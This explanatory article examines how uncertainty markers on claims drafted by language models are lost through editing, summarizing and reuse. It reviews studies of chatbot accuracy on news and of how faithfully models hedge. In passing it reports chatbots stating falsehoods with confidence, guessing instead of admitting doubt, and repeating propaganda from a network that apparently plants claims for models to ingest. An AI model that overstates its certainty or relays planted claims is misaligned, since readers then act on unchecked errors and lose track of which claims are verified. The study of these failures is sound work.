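# How uncertainty markers on claims drafted by language models survive editing, summarizing and reuse

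## What is an uncertainty marker, and where does a drafted claim go next?

An uncertainty marker is anything in a text that signals that a particular claim should not be taken as established: a "may", an "according to the ministry", a bracketed "[unverified]", a gap where a source should be. A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself, such as "the bridge closed on 9 November". Writers have long used uncertainty markers, but markers matter more now because large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce large amounts of text that nobody has checked, and people rarely leave that text where it first appeared. They edit it, shorten it, paste it into other documents and file it, often using another model. The claim may lose its marker along the way, and a later reader can't easily tell whether someone checked it in the meantime.

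### How a model drafts

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), adding it to the text so far, and repeating this until the passage is finished. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning, usually with human feedback on its answers, then makes its replies more helpful. No step in the writing process checks whether a sentence is true, so invented sentences can be as well written as true ones. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

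Language models almost never misspell a word, but they do get dates wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain the difference by the patterns in the training text. Spelling and grammar recur constantly, so a model can learn them. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and if the training text never mentions it, the model can only guess. In a simplified setting, the paper shows that after pre-training, a model's hallucination rate on some type of fact should be roughly at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but it also takes place under an incentive to guess, because most tests of models give a point for a right answer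 and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also uses the birthday example, noting that a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring.

Recent events are also awkward because they may fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Most assistants can now search the web, which helps a good deal, but a model can misread the page it finds. Sharpton and colleagues describe search and similar tools as "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it".

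A language model writes fluently whether or not anyone has checked the claim, so fluent wording is no sign of checking. With a human author it was at least weak evidence, because a person who took care over the sentences had often taken some over the facts.

An uncertainty marker also affects how much responsibility a speaker takes for a claim. Benton and van Elswyk (2020) observe in *Hedged Assertion* that someone who says "Jane left the party" takes responsibility for its being true, and that adding "I think" reduces that responsibility. A model's draft has no obvious speaker. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that language models cannot assert anything, because assertion is a social practice in which others can sanction the asserter, though people can use models to generate assertions on their own behalf. On that view, an unmarked sentence in a draft becomes an assertion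 only when a person sends it out, and it is then that person's assertion even if they only skimmed it. One can doubt this argument about models and still accept that people are responsible for the drafts they send.

### The kinds of marker

The same claim can carry its marker in several ways.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Ordinary words that weaken the commitment | "The bridge may have closed on 9 November." |
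| Attribution | Words that assign the claim to a source instead of asserting it | "According to the county, the bridge closed on 9 November." |
| Tag | An explicit label beside the claim | "The bridge closed on 9 November [unverified]." |
| Placeholder | A gap for someone to fill later | "The bridge closed on [check date]." |
| Margin comment | A note anchored to the claim but outside the running text | "Ring the county about this date." |
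| Disclaimer | One warning for the whole document | "AI-generated draft. Check facts before use." |

The line between hedges and attributions is a little blurred. Benton and van Elswyk divide hedges into attitudinal ones ("I think"), which convey that the speaker is unsure, and evidential ones ("reportedly"), which convey that the evidence is weak. "Reportedly" comes close to an attribution, but the useful difference is that an attribution names someone the reader could ask. Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, give an example of what linguists call a weasel, a sentence beginning "Some note that", which has the form of an attribution but names nobody.

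Not every "may" or "probably" is an uncertainty marker. "Jane probably left" is a plain answer about a probability if the question is who probably left the party, but a hedged answer about Jane if the question is who left. Benton and van Elswyk use this pair to show that the same expression can belong either to the content of a statement or to the speaker's commitment to it. An editor can fully check "The forecast gives a 60% chance of rain" against the forecast, and the 60% still has to stay afterward because it is part of the content. "If it rains, we'll stay in", which Kolagar and Zarcone list among the expressions of uncertainty, likewise loses its meaning without the "if". A program that only counts the "mays" in a text before and after a rewrite can't distinguish the two uses.

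### What a marker can mean

A reader who sees "[unverified]" or "possibly" might conclude that the model was unsure, that nobody has checked the claim, however sure the model was, or that someone has checked and found only a poor source. If the claim is unchecked, someone needs to look it up, whereas if it is weakly sourced, they need to find a better source.

Wikipedia's editors have for years used separate tags to distinguish such cases. In the copy of Wikipedia's instructions on the wiki Capipedia, "dubious" is for statements that the editor thinks are incorrect, and "citation needed" is for statements without a source. Other tags mark sources that may be unreliable and statements that still need to be checked against their cited source. Capipedia's *Template:Better source needed/doc* covers claims whose source is not good enough. Unlike the other tags, the one in Capipedia's *Template:Failed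 verification/doc* records the result of a check, in which an editor read the cited source and did not find the claim there. Deleting that tag without checking the source again loses this finding, which is more than the request for a source that is lost when "citation needed" is deleted.

Text from a language model rarely has this precision. A "may" in a draft could reflect the model's uncertainty, a cautious source it was paraphrasing, or a habit of style. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes in its title between a model's internal confidence, the confidence its words express and the confidence people perceive, and these may not agree. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds, whatever the writer or model believes. Verification status is separate, and covers whether someone has checked the claim against evidence, who checked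 it and what they found.

An uncertainty marker describes what somebody knows about a claim, or at least what they have recorded about it. It doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The bridge may have closed on 9 November even if the model was unsure of the date or took it from a residents' forum, and a confident model may have the date wrong. Plenty of claims that nobody has checked are true.

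### One briefing note, from draft to archive

Marker loss occurs when a claim survives but its uncertainty marker does not stay with it at full strength, even though nobody has checked the claim in between. The new version may omit the marker (deleted), use a milder one (weakened), or keep it but no longer connect it to the claim (detached). Someone can also copy the claim from an unchanged original and leave the marker behind.

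Suppose an official in a transport department needs a note on a bridge closure. She asks a model for a draft and gets three claims, under a header that reads "AI-generated draft, not checked":

1. The Tarrow Bridge closed to all traffic on 9 November [unverified].
2. Corrosion in a main cable may have caused the closure.
3. According to a post on a residents' forum, repairs will cost £40 million.

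The tag means that nobody has checked the date. The "may" marks the cause as uncertain because the model found no account of it. The attribution points to a weak source. In this invented example, the official does not yet know that the bridge did close on 9 November, that the problem was a cracked bearing and not the cable, or that the repairs will cost £14 million.

She saves a copy of the draft in a shared folder and starts to edit. She rings the county's bridge engineer, who confirms the date. She then deletes the tag, which is a proper removal because the date has been checked, and records the call in a margin comment with the engineer's name and the day. She does not think to ask about the cause or the cost. Next she has the model tighten the page. It changes "may have caused" to "probably caused", a weaker hedge. It also cuts "according to a post on a residents' forum" from the third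 sentence and puts the forum in a list of sources at the foot of the page, detached from the figure that came from it. A careful reader could still find the forum there, but would have to guess what it was a source for.

Her director wants a summary, and the model writes, "Cable corrosion closed the Tarrow Bridge on 9 November." The hedge is now gone entirely. This is also certainty inflation, a rewrite that states a claim more firmly than its source did. Certainty inflation can happen without the loss of a hedge or tag, as when "The county plans to reopen the bridge in March" becomes "The bridge will reopen in March." The summary also puts a checked date and an unchecked cause in the same sentence, so readers who know the date is right will be more likely to believe the cause.

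Meanwhile, a colleague in finance is drafting a budget paper and points the assistant to the shared folder. The new paper includes the line "Repairs to the Tarrow Bridge will cost £40 million." The briefing note still has its header and list of sources, but neither appears with the sentence in the new paper.

Common office software can do all of these steps. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* describes one assistant that drafts, rewrites passages more concisely, summarizes documents and draws on the user's other files, emails and meetings. Its suggested prompts include "Summarize this document in five bullets." Microsoft's *Draft and add content with Copilot in Word* describes starting a new text from an existing document. In an announcement of new features, Microsoft said users could base a draft on up to 20 earlier items, or on a folder, from which Copilot takes the ten most recent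 files. In shared documents, according to Microsoft, Copilot previews its changes and waits for approval, which gives a person who is looking for a missing "may" the chance to notice it.

In the last step, someone runs a cleaning tool over the note and files it in the archive. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* explains that Word's Document Inspector can remove comments, tracked changes, headers, footers and watermarks, and recommends using it on a copy because the removed material can't always be recovered. People have good reasons to do this, mostly privacy. But the disclaimer was in the header and the record of the phone call was in a comment, so the tool removes both. The archived note has lost its provenance, the record of where its claims came from, what supports them and who has changed them.

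Different edits evidently remove different kinds of marker. A cleaning tool that removes comments and headers will leave hedges and visible tags in the body text intact. Rewriting for brevity does roughly the opposite, because people often cut phrases such as "may have" and "according to a post on a residents' forum" to save space.

A year later, a search for the cost of the repairs returns the briefing note and the budget paper. Both give £40 million. This looks like corroboration, but both figures come from the same forum post.

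### Proper removal, and two ways to fail

The date in the archived note has no tag because an engineer confirmed it. The cause in the summary lost its hedge when a model shortened the sentence, yet the two claims look the same on the page. Proper removal differs from marker loss in that someone checked the claim, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether anyone did.

Checking a claim can also lead to correcting it or keeping its marker. If the official had asked the engineer about the cost, the answer would have been £14 million, and she would have needed to correct the claim. If she had checked only the forum post, she would have confirmed that somebody wrote "£40 million" but not that the bill was that high, so she would have needed to keep the attribution. How much evidence justifies removing a marker depends on an organization's review rules.

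The system can fail quickly when a false claim loses its marker, as the cable corrosion claim did, and people act on it. It can also fail slowly, when markers stay on claims that have since been confirmed. The original draft in the shared folder still has "[unverified]" beside a date that the engineer confirmed long ago, because nobody updated that copy after the call. One stale tag does no harm, but if the folder holds hundreds of them, most on claims that everyone in the office knows are true, readers will learn to ignore the tag, even on false claims.

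Preventing one failure tends to make the other more likely. If nobody may delete a marker, false claims keep theirs, but so does every other marked claim. The disclaimer at the top of every AI-generated draft already has nearly the same effect. It applies the same warning to the date, the cause and the cost, so it doesn't help the official decide which to ask the engineer about.

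## How often do language models misstate recent events?

Assistants that can search the web now answer most questions about the day's news correctly. In a February 2026 test, the best of them got about one multiple-choice question in twenty wrong. Other recent tests found much higher error rates, partly because their questions were trickier and partly because some graded whole answers instead of single facts. The official with the bridge note can't use one error rate from these tests to decide how much to check, but the tests give her a fair idea of where errors are likely.

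### Why recent events are hard

If something changed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the model still has the old answer and may well give it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of four assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, contains many examples. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

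Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that telling a model today's date only partly helps. They asked models what year it was, and also gave them openings such as "In 2024 there", with different years, to see whether "was" was a more likely next word than a present or future form such as "is" or "will". They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely. When the prompt specified a year, models stated that year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but their implied year matched it only 1.7% of the time. These were fairly small open models, so the result may not carry over to commercial assistants. It would fit some of the odder answers in the EBU study, though. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT each described Donald Trump's re-election as something that might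 happen, and Gemini did so while citing a White House page with the correct information.

Web search should fix most of this, but only if the assistant runs a search. Searches use computing power and keep the user waiting, so an automatic routing system determines which questions get one. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) notes that companies don't disclose how this routing works. If the system wrongly relies on training data, the user gets an old answer, possibly with no sign that it is old.

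A search can also return a bad page. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used one of the broadcaster's satirical segments as a serious source. Some people also plant pages for models to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested chatbots on claims from Pravda, a Russian network that it describes as designed to infect AI models. The chatbots repeated such claims or failed to respond 24% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors where doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*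 (2026). Those conditions often hold in the first hours after an event.

A model can also rely on a good page that is about something slightly different, which *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls source divergence. One question in the study was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. A BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, but a model found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The model had invented nothing, and its link led to a respectable source. Models can get dates wrong in the same way, because a report may give separate dates for the event, the report's publication and an earlier vote or decree. They can also merge reports from different stages of one story. Sometimes they describe an event that never happened, such as the West Ham match in a police report.

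In many of these cases the right reply would have been "I don't know" or "the reports disagree", but assistants rarely give it. In the EBU study they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). This fits the incentive to guess that OpenAI describes, and the effect is worst when the facts are still changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had significant faults, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup, which had been settled for years.

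### What web search changes

Suzgun and colleagues gave the same models the same questions about US and Canadian news with and without search. The models got 51–61% right without search, while most got around 90% or more with it. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%, and the models could work out some answers from information they already had about a running story. Search still raised accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

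Most of the remaining errors came from failing to find the right source. Of the 1,497 errors that the researchers could classify across the study's six languages, 38.8% occurred because the model failed to find relevant material, and 32.7% because it found a related source with different details. Misreading the right source accounted for only 3.3%, and confusion about time for 1.8%, although the researchers think some time errors were counted in other categories. Readers who follow the news may notice the outdated answers that models without search tend to give. They will have more trouble spotting the error that a model with search is more likely to make, which is to give a current answer, with a link, to a slightly different question.

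Another 1.5% of the errors came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as confusing "proposed" with "enacted". This probably understates how often models do it in ordinary prose, because the questions mostly asked for names, figures and places. The researchers also found that the model that wrote their questions from BBC articles had changed "more than 34%" to "34%" in some of them.

Search also led chatbots to answer more questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining answers, which debunked the claim, rose from 51% to 65%, so both false and correct answers became more common because the chatbots had stopped declining. Axios' *Popular chatbots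 amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly reported that web access and fewer refusals had made chatbots more useful for some prompts but had also led them to spread more falsehoods. For someone who drafts with a model, a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer because it leaves a gap in the text, much as a placeholder does.

### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU study is still the largest in which journalists graded the answers. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers, calling a fault significant if it made a material difference, which for accuracy meant that it could materially mislead the reader.

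At least one significant fault appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The share of answers that were false is much closer to 20% than to the 45% people often quote for it, because an answer with a sourcing fault may be entirely true but cite a page that doesn't support it.

Gemini also raised the average. It had significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure would have been about 18% and the overall figure about 34%. The four had similar rates of significant accuracy faults, at 18–22%.

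These figures are shares of answers, and one answer contains many claims. If each answer contains ten claims, all equally and independently likely to be wrong, a fifth of answers will contain an error when only about 2% of claims are wrong. Real errors probably cluster more than that, but an editor can still expect most sentences in a typical answer to be true.

The BBC had run a similar test of its own in December 2024. Between that round and the later one, the share of answers in its sample with any significant fault fell from 51% to 37%, while the share with accuracy faults fell less, from 31% to 25%. The real improvement may have been larger, because the earlier round used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants and the later one used free versions. But the broadcasters had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which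 would have made that round easier. The samples were also small, at 362 and 237 answers.

The EBU doesn't appear to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU appeal from July 2026, still used the 2025 figures.

### Tests from 2026

Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models on more recent news. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they took articles from six BBC services and generated 25 multiple-choice questions per service, 2,100 in all, about details such as a figure, a place or who had said something. Six models answered with search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, got 69.0%.

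People who ask for a briefing note don't usually supply five possible answers, so the researchers repeated the test without the options on one day in April. Accuracy over 850 paired answers fell from 86.9% to about 71%. That average includes the weak GPT-4o mini, and the strongest models lost only 11–13 points. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 79.3% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, mainly because searches in Hindi tended to return English pages with different details. All the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

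Models made far more errors when the question itself contained a mistake. For four of the models, the researchers altered one detail in questions about real events and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". In one question, they attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation that the article had attributed to the Center for Progressive Reform. The four models had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions, but their scores on the altered ones ranged from 70% (Grok 4) to 19% (GPT-5), and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, and they treat the results as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday use. But people do misremember things, and an official who asks a model to expand her rough notes may supply such an error herself.

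Other 2026 tests used only false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. The monitor's public page for May lists the same chatbots but gives no rate.

In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Unlike most of these studies, NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search links did, but the AI summaries above the links did worse than the links. So someone who searches by hand instead of using a chatbot won't necessarily do better.

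In one of the failures, the uncertainty marker came too late to do much good. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and began giving details. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Anyone who copied only the opening into a note would have included the claim and the false attribution without the warning.

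Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has asked chatbots about claims it was about to write up. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, many of them about fake or mislabeled pictures. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown.

### How far the figures compare

| Test | Questions | Who graded | Versions | Result |
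|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | 30 common audience questions | 271 journalists | Free consumer versions | Significant accuracy faults in 20% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,100 on details of same-day news | Automatic scoring | Developer access, with search | 4–31% wrong, depending on the model |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in circulation | NewsGuard | 11 leading chatbots | False claims in more than 28% of answers |
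| NPR, July 2026 | 30 on 15 false stories | NPR, from NewsGuard's fact checks | Six chatbots with web access | About a quarter not clearly debunked |
| Full Fact, from February 2026 | Claims it was checking | Full Fact | Developer access, some older models | 39 major errors, no rate |

The choice of questions probably explains more of the spread than anything else. The EBU took its questions from real audience searches, regardless of difficulty, and some, such as where Elon Musk is from, weren't about recent events. NewsGuard chooses claims that are already misleading people. In the August 2025 audit that Euronews (2025) describes, it asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as though the claim were true, and with a malicious prompt meant to get around safeguards. This is a reasonable way to test whether propagandists can use a chatbot, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary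 draft is wrong.

NewsGuard's audits are also small. Each chatbot is asked about ten claims in three ways, which gives 30 answers, so the 10% error rate for Claude that The Decoder reported from August 2025 amounts to three answers. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the combined rate of false answers and non-responses at 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. The rate probably changed because the audits used different claims, since the models are unlikely to have improved that much and then got worse again within two months. Comparisons between the January 2026 figure and earlier ones are therefore unreliable.

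None of the graders was ideal. The EBU's journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, but they worked for broadcasters that have a stake in how assistants treat their news. Suzgun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write the questions, and it then got the highest score on them, though it beat Grok 4 by less than a point. For the test without answer options, they used three models as graders, which agreed on 94.7% of answers. One of the three, Gemini 3 Pro, was also being tested. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, and Google objected that many of these answers had given useful context and links.

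It's also hard to say which product some of the figures describe. Google and OpenAI both complained that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the chatbots most people see, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when it retried them on its own website. The EBU tested what free users got in mid-2025, but ChatGPT's default model had changed before the report came out. Developers have released newer models since all of these tests, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of error than to current error rates. The newer models may well do better on ordinary questions, but it's less clear that they can avoid the retrieval errors, since some of those depend on what is on the web and which pages publishers let them read.

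### When a model doubts a real event

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why this had happened, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The free version of ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

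The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, and Wired called its answer expected behavior, but CJR disagreed. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the earlier error more likely occurred because ChatGPT had not searched the web. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Events surprising enough to look like hoaxes most need a proper search, but may be less likely to get one.

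Suppose someone had given that model a draft on the same morning and asked it to tag any doubtful claims. The draft includes the news that US forces have captured Maduro and a background paragraph, left over from last year, in which he is president and governs from Caracas. Working only from its training data, the model would put "[unverified]" beside the capture, which is true, and leave the outdated background untagged. An editor who trusted the tags might then delete the report of the capture and leave the background unchanged.

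The tag "[unverified]" would correctly show that the model had no support for the capture, but not whether it had searched and found nothing or had never searched. A note such as "later than my training data, no search made" would make that clear, and the editor's obvious response would be to search. A date alone may not be enough. Perplexity's answer gave a date for its claim that Maduro was president, "as of late 2025", but still called the user's whole premise unsupported.

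Two retellings of Wired's story then presented Maduro's capture, a real event, as invented. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* described it as a "fabricated scenario" that Wired had used to test the chatbots. Irshad (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News*, called it a "fictional event" and ChatGPT's denial "factually correct". Neither page discloses whether a model helped to write it. Later searches may find these false descriptions of the capture.

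Chatbots have also made errors about images and older events. Full Fact recorded Gemini 3.1 Pro labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and Grok denying that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, Gemini and Grok reportedly attributed an authentic photograph of graves in Minab, Iran, to disasters in other countries. In the EBU study, Gemini told two broadcasters that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, although two had spent nine months there on a mission planned for eight days.

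The frequency of such denials is unknown because most of these tests could hardly detect them. NewsGuard and NPR used only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would have received a perfect score. The main questions from Suzgun and colleagues were about real events, but the answer options were written as if the events had happened, which left little room to deny them. A test that measures both errors would have to mix surprising events that happened with ones that didn't, and ask about them within hours.

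## Do the markers that models add fall on the claims that are wrong?

An uncertainty marker helps a checker find errors only if false claims are more likely to carry it than true ones. Models do seem to mark false claims more often, but the pattern is rough, and they fail to mark the errors they make consistently. They also leave some warnings out of their reports.

### What markers are worth to a checker

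Suppose a model drafts 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It marks 60 of the false claims, but also 135 of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 60 | 135 | 195 | 31% |
| Unmarked | 40 | 765 | 805 | 5% |
| All claims | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A checker who has time for 100 claims will find about 10 false ones if she picks claims at random, about 31 if she picks only marked claims, and about 5 if she picks only unmarked ones. The markers therefore help her find about three times as many false claims as random picking does, for the same amount of work. If an editor deletes the markers before she sees the draft, she will find only about 10.

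More than two-thirds of these markers are on true claims. This isn't a serious problem for the checker, but it means she shouldn't delete every marked claim, because she would lose 135 true claims to remove 60 false ones. She also can't assume that the unmarked claims are safe. After she has found her 31 false claims, 69 remain in the draft, and 40 of those have no marker. If she had time to check all 195 marked claims, she would find 60 errors, and would then have to check about 20 unmarked claims to find each additional error.

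The figures also depend on the topic. Suppose the model again marks 60% of false claims and 15% of true ones, but in a draft about a developing story, where 30% of the claims are false. Then 63% of the marked claims are false, and so are 17% of the unmarked ones. In a draft about settled matters, where only 2% of the claims are false, about 8% of the marked claims are false. An unmarked claim about a developing story can therefore be more likely to be false than a marked claim about a settled matter, so someone checking both drafts shouldn't go by the markers alone.

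### Internal and expressed confidence

Filling in a table like this for a real model means checking every claim, which is slow. Many researchers have studied the narrower question of whether the confidence that a model's words express matches its internal confidence. They usually estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

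Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, define a model's confidence in a claim as the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Suppose someone asks a model 20 times why the Tarrow Bridge closed, and 9 of the answers are consistent with cable corrosion. The model's confidence in that cause is then 9/20, or 0.45. The researchers use studies of how people interpret uncertainty words to place the model's wording on the same scale. For example, "possible" covers confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, and "very likely" from 0.80 to 0.90. If the model writes "Cable corrosion closed the bridge", which sounds certain, the gap between wording and confidence is about 0.55. If it writes "It is possible that cable corrosion closed the bridge", there is almost no gap.

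An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap across its claims. To score a whole model, the researchers sort its answers into ten bands of internal confidence and average faithfulness across the bands, so that many easy questions don't mask poor hedging on the hard ones. A perfect model scores 1. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its wording fits its internal confidence only when that confidence is high.

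Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still be wrong. A model whose training data ended in 2024, asked 20 times without web search who governs Venezuela, would probably have named Maduro every time. Its internal confidence would be close to 1, so an unmarked sentence would be faithful, but that sentence has been false since January 2026. An assistant that finds the same unsuitable web page on every search has the same problem. Repeating a question exposes guesses better, such as a stranger's birthday, because the model is likely to guess a different date each time. Even perfectly faithful markers would therefore flag many invented details but miss many outdated facts and retrieval errors. Retrieval errors made up most of the mistakes that Suzgun and colleagues classified in assistants with search.

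### From too few hedges to badly matched ones

A few years ago, the main problem was that models rarely hedged. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. The format probably lowered that figure, since "(A)" is a natural reply to a multiple-choice question.

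The researchers also tried prompts that asked for reasoning, a level of certainty or both. Across these prompts, 20% of answers expressed confidence and 14% expressed doubt. Of the confident answers, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged ones. Hedging was therefore some guide to which answers were wrong, but someone who checked only the hedged answers would have missed many errors in the confident ones.

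Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence to training on human feedback. In the GPT and Llama 2 families, versions without this training produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and versions with it did the reverse. They also tested a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between answers and used to score new answers during training. It gave plain statements an average of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. It scored only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, so it penalized the wording itself, whether or not the doubt was justified. The people's own preference against hedging was much weaker. Hedges and similar expressions appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

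Models now hedge a lot when asked to, but the hedges often don't match their confidence. When Eikema and colleagues gave three open models an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52–0.53 for faithfulness, about what a model that never hedges would get. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to 0.55–0.59.

Larger commercial models do somewhat better. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tested three of them with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. On a revised version of the score, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. They also answered 69–78% of the questions correctly, so they had fewer errors to mark. None of these studies repeats the 2023 count of unprompted markers on the newest models, so it's unclear how often these models hedge without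 being asked.

### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

The faithfulness score assumes that models use words such as "possible" the way people do. A model might instead write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is high. That would mislead an ordinary reader, but a checker who knew the pattern could correct for it if the model followed it consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. For each marker, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing it, which gave a small dictionary of what each marker meant for that model. They treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too. They then tested the dictionary on new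 questions.

It worked fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, where a marker's average differed from the model's confidence in each sentence by 0.08–0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error rose to 0.12–0.29. A low error doesn't prove that the markers are informative, though, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will have a low error whatever words it uses.

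The markers' averages were also close together. Their standard deviation was at most 29% of their mean, and only 8% in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model's averages had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14 (20% of the mean), most of them would fall between 0.56 and 0.84, so "perhaps" and "probably" could differ only a little. Liu and Cohan found that larger models used their markers more consistently, but didn't distinguish between them any better.

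Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their markers across datasets came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets (1 would mean the same order every time) fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It held steady for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

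This means a checker learns more from whether a model hedged than from which hedge it chose. She could sensibly start with the hedged claims, but would gain little by sorting them into "may" and "probably". When the model changed "may have caused" to "probably caused" in the bridge note, perhaps little information about its confidence was lost, but readers would still have taken "probably" as the stronger word.

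A model can also use the same phrase at different levels of confidence on easy and hard tasks. In several models, a marker's average confidence was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6. A checker who learns that the claims a model marks "likely" are usually right about geography shouldn't expect the same of its "likely" claims about last night's election. Still, in the examples that Liu and Cohan plot, wrong answers tended to come with markers associated with lower confidence.

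### Training models to hedge faithfully

Eikema and colleagues call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It uses the model's own disagreements to make training examples:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from its other answers to the same question.
4. Add the hedge that people associate with that level of confidence.
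5. Put the hedged claims back together and train the model on the result.

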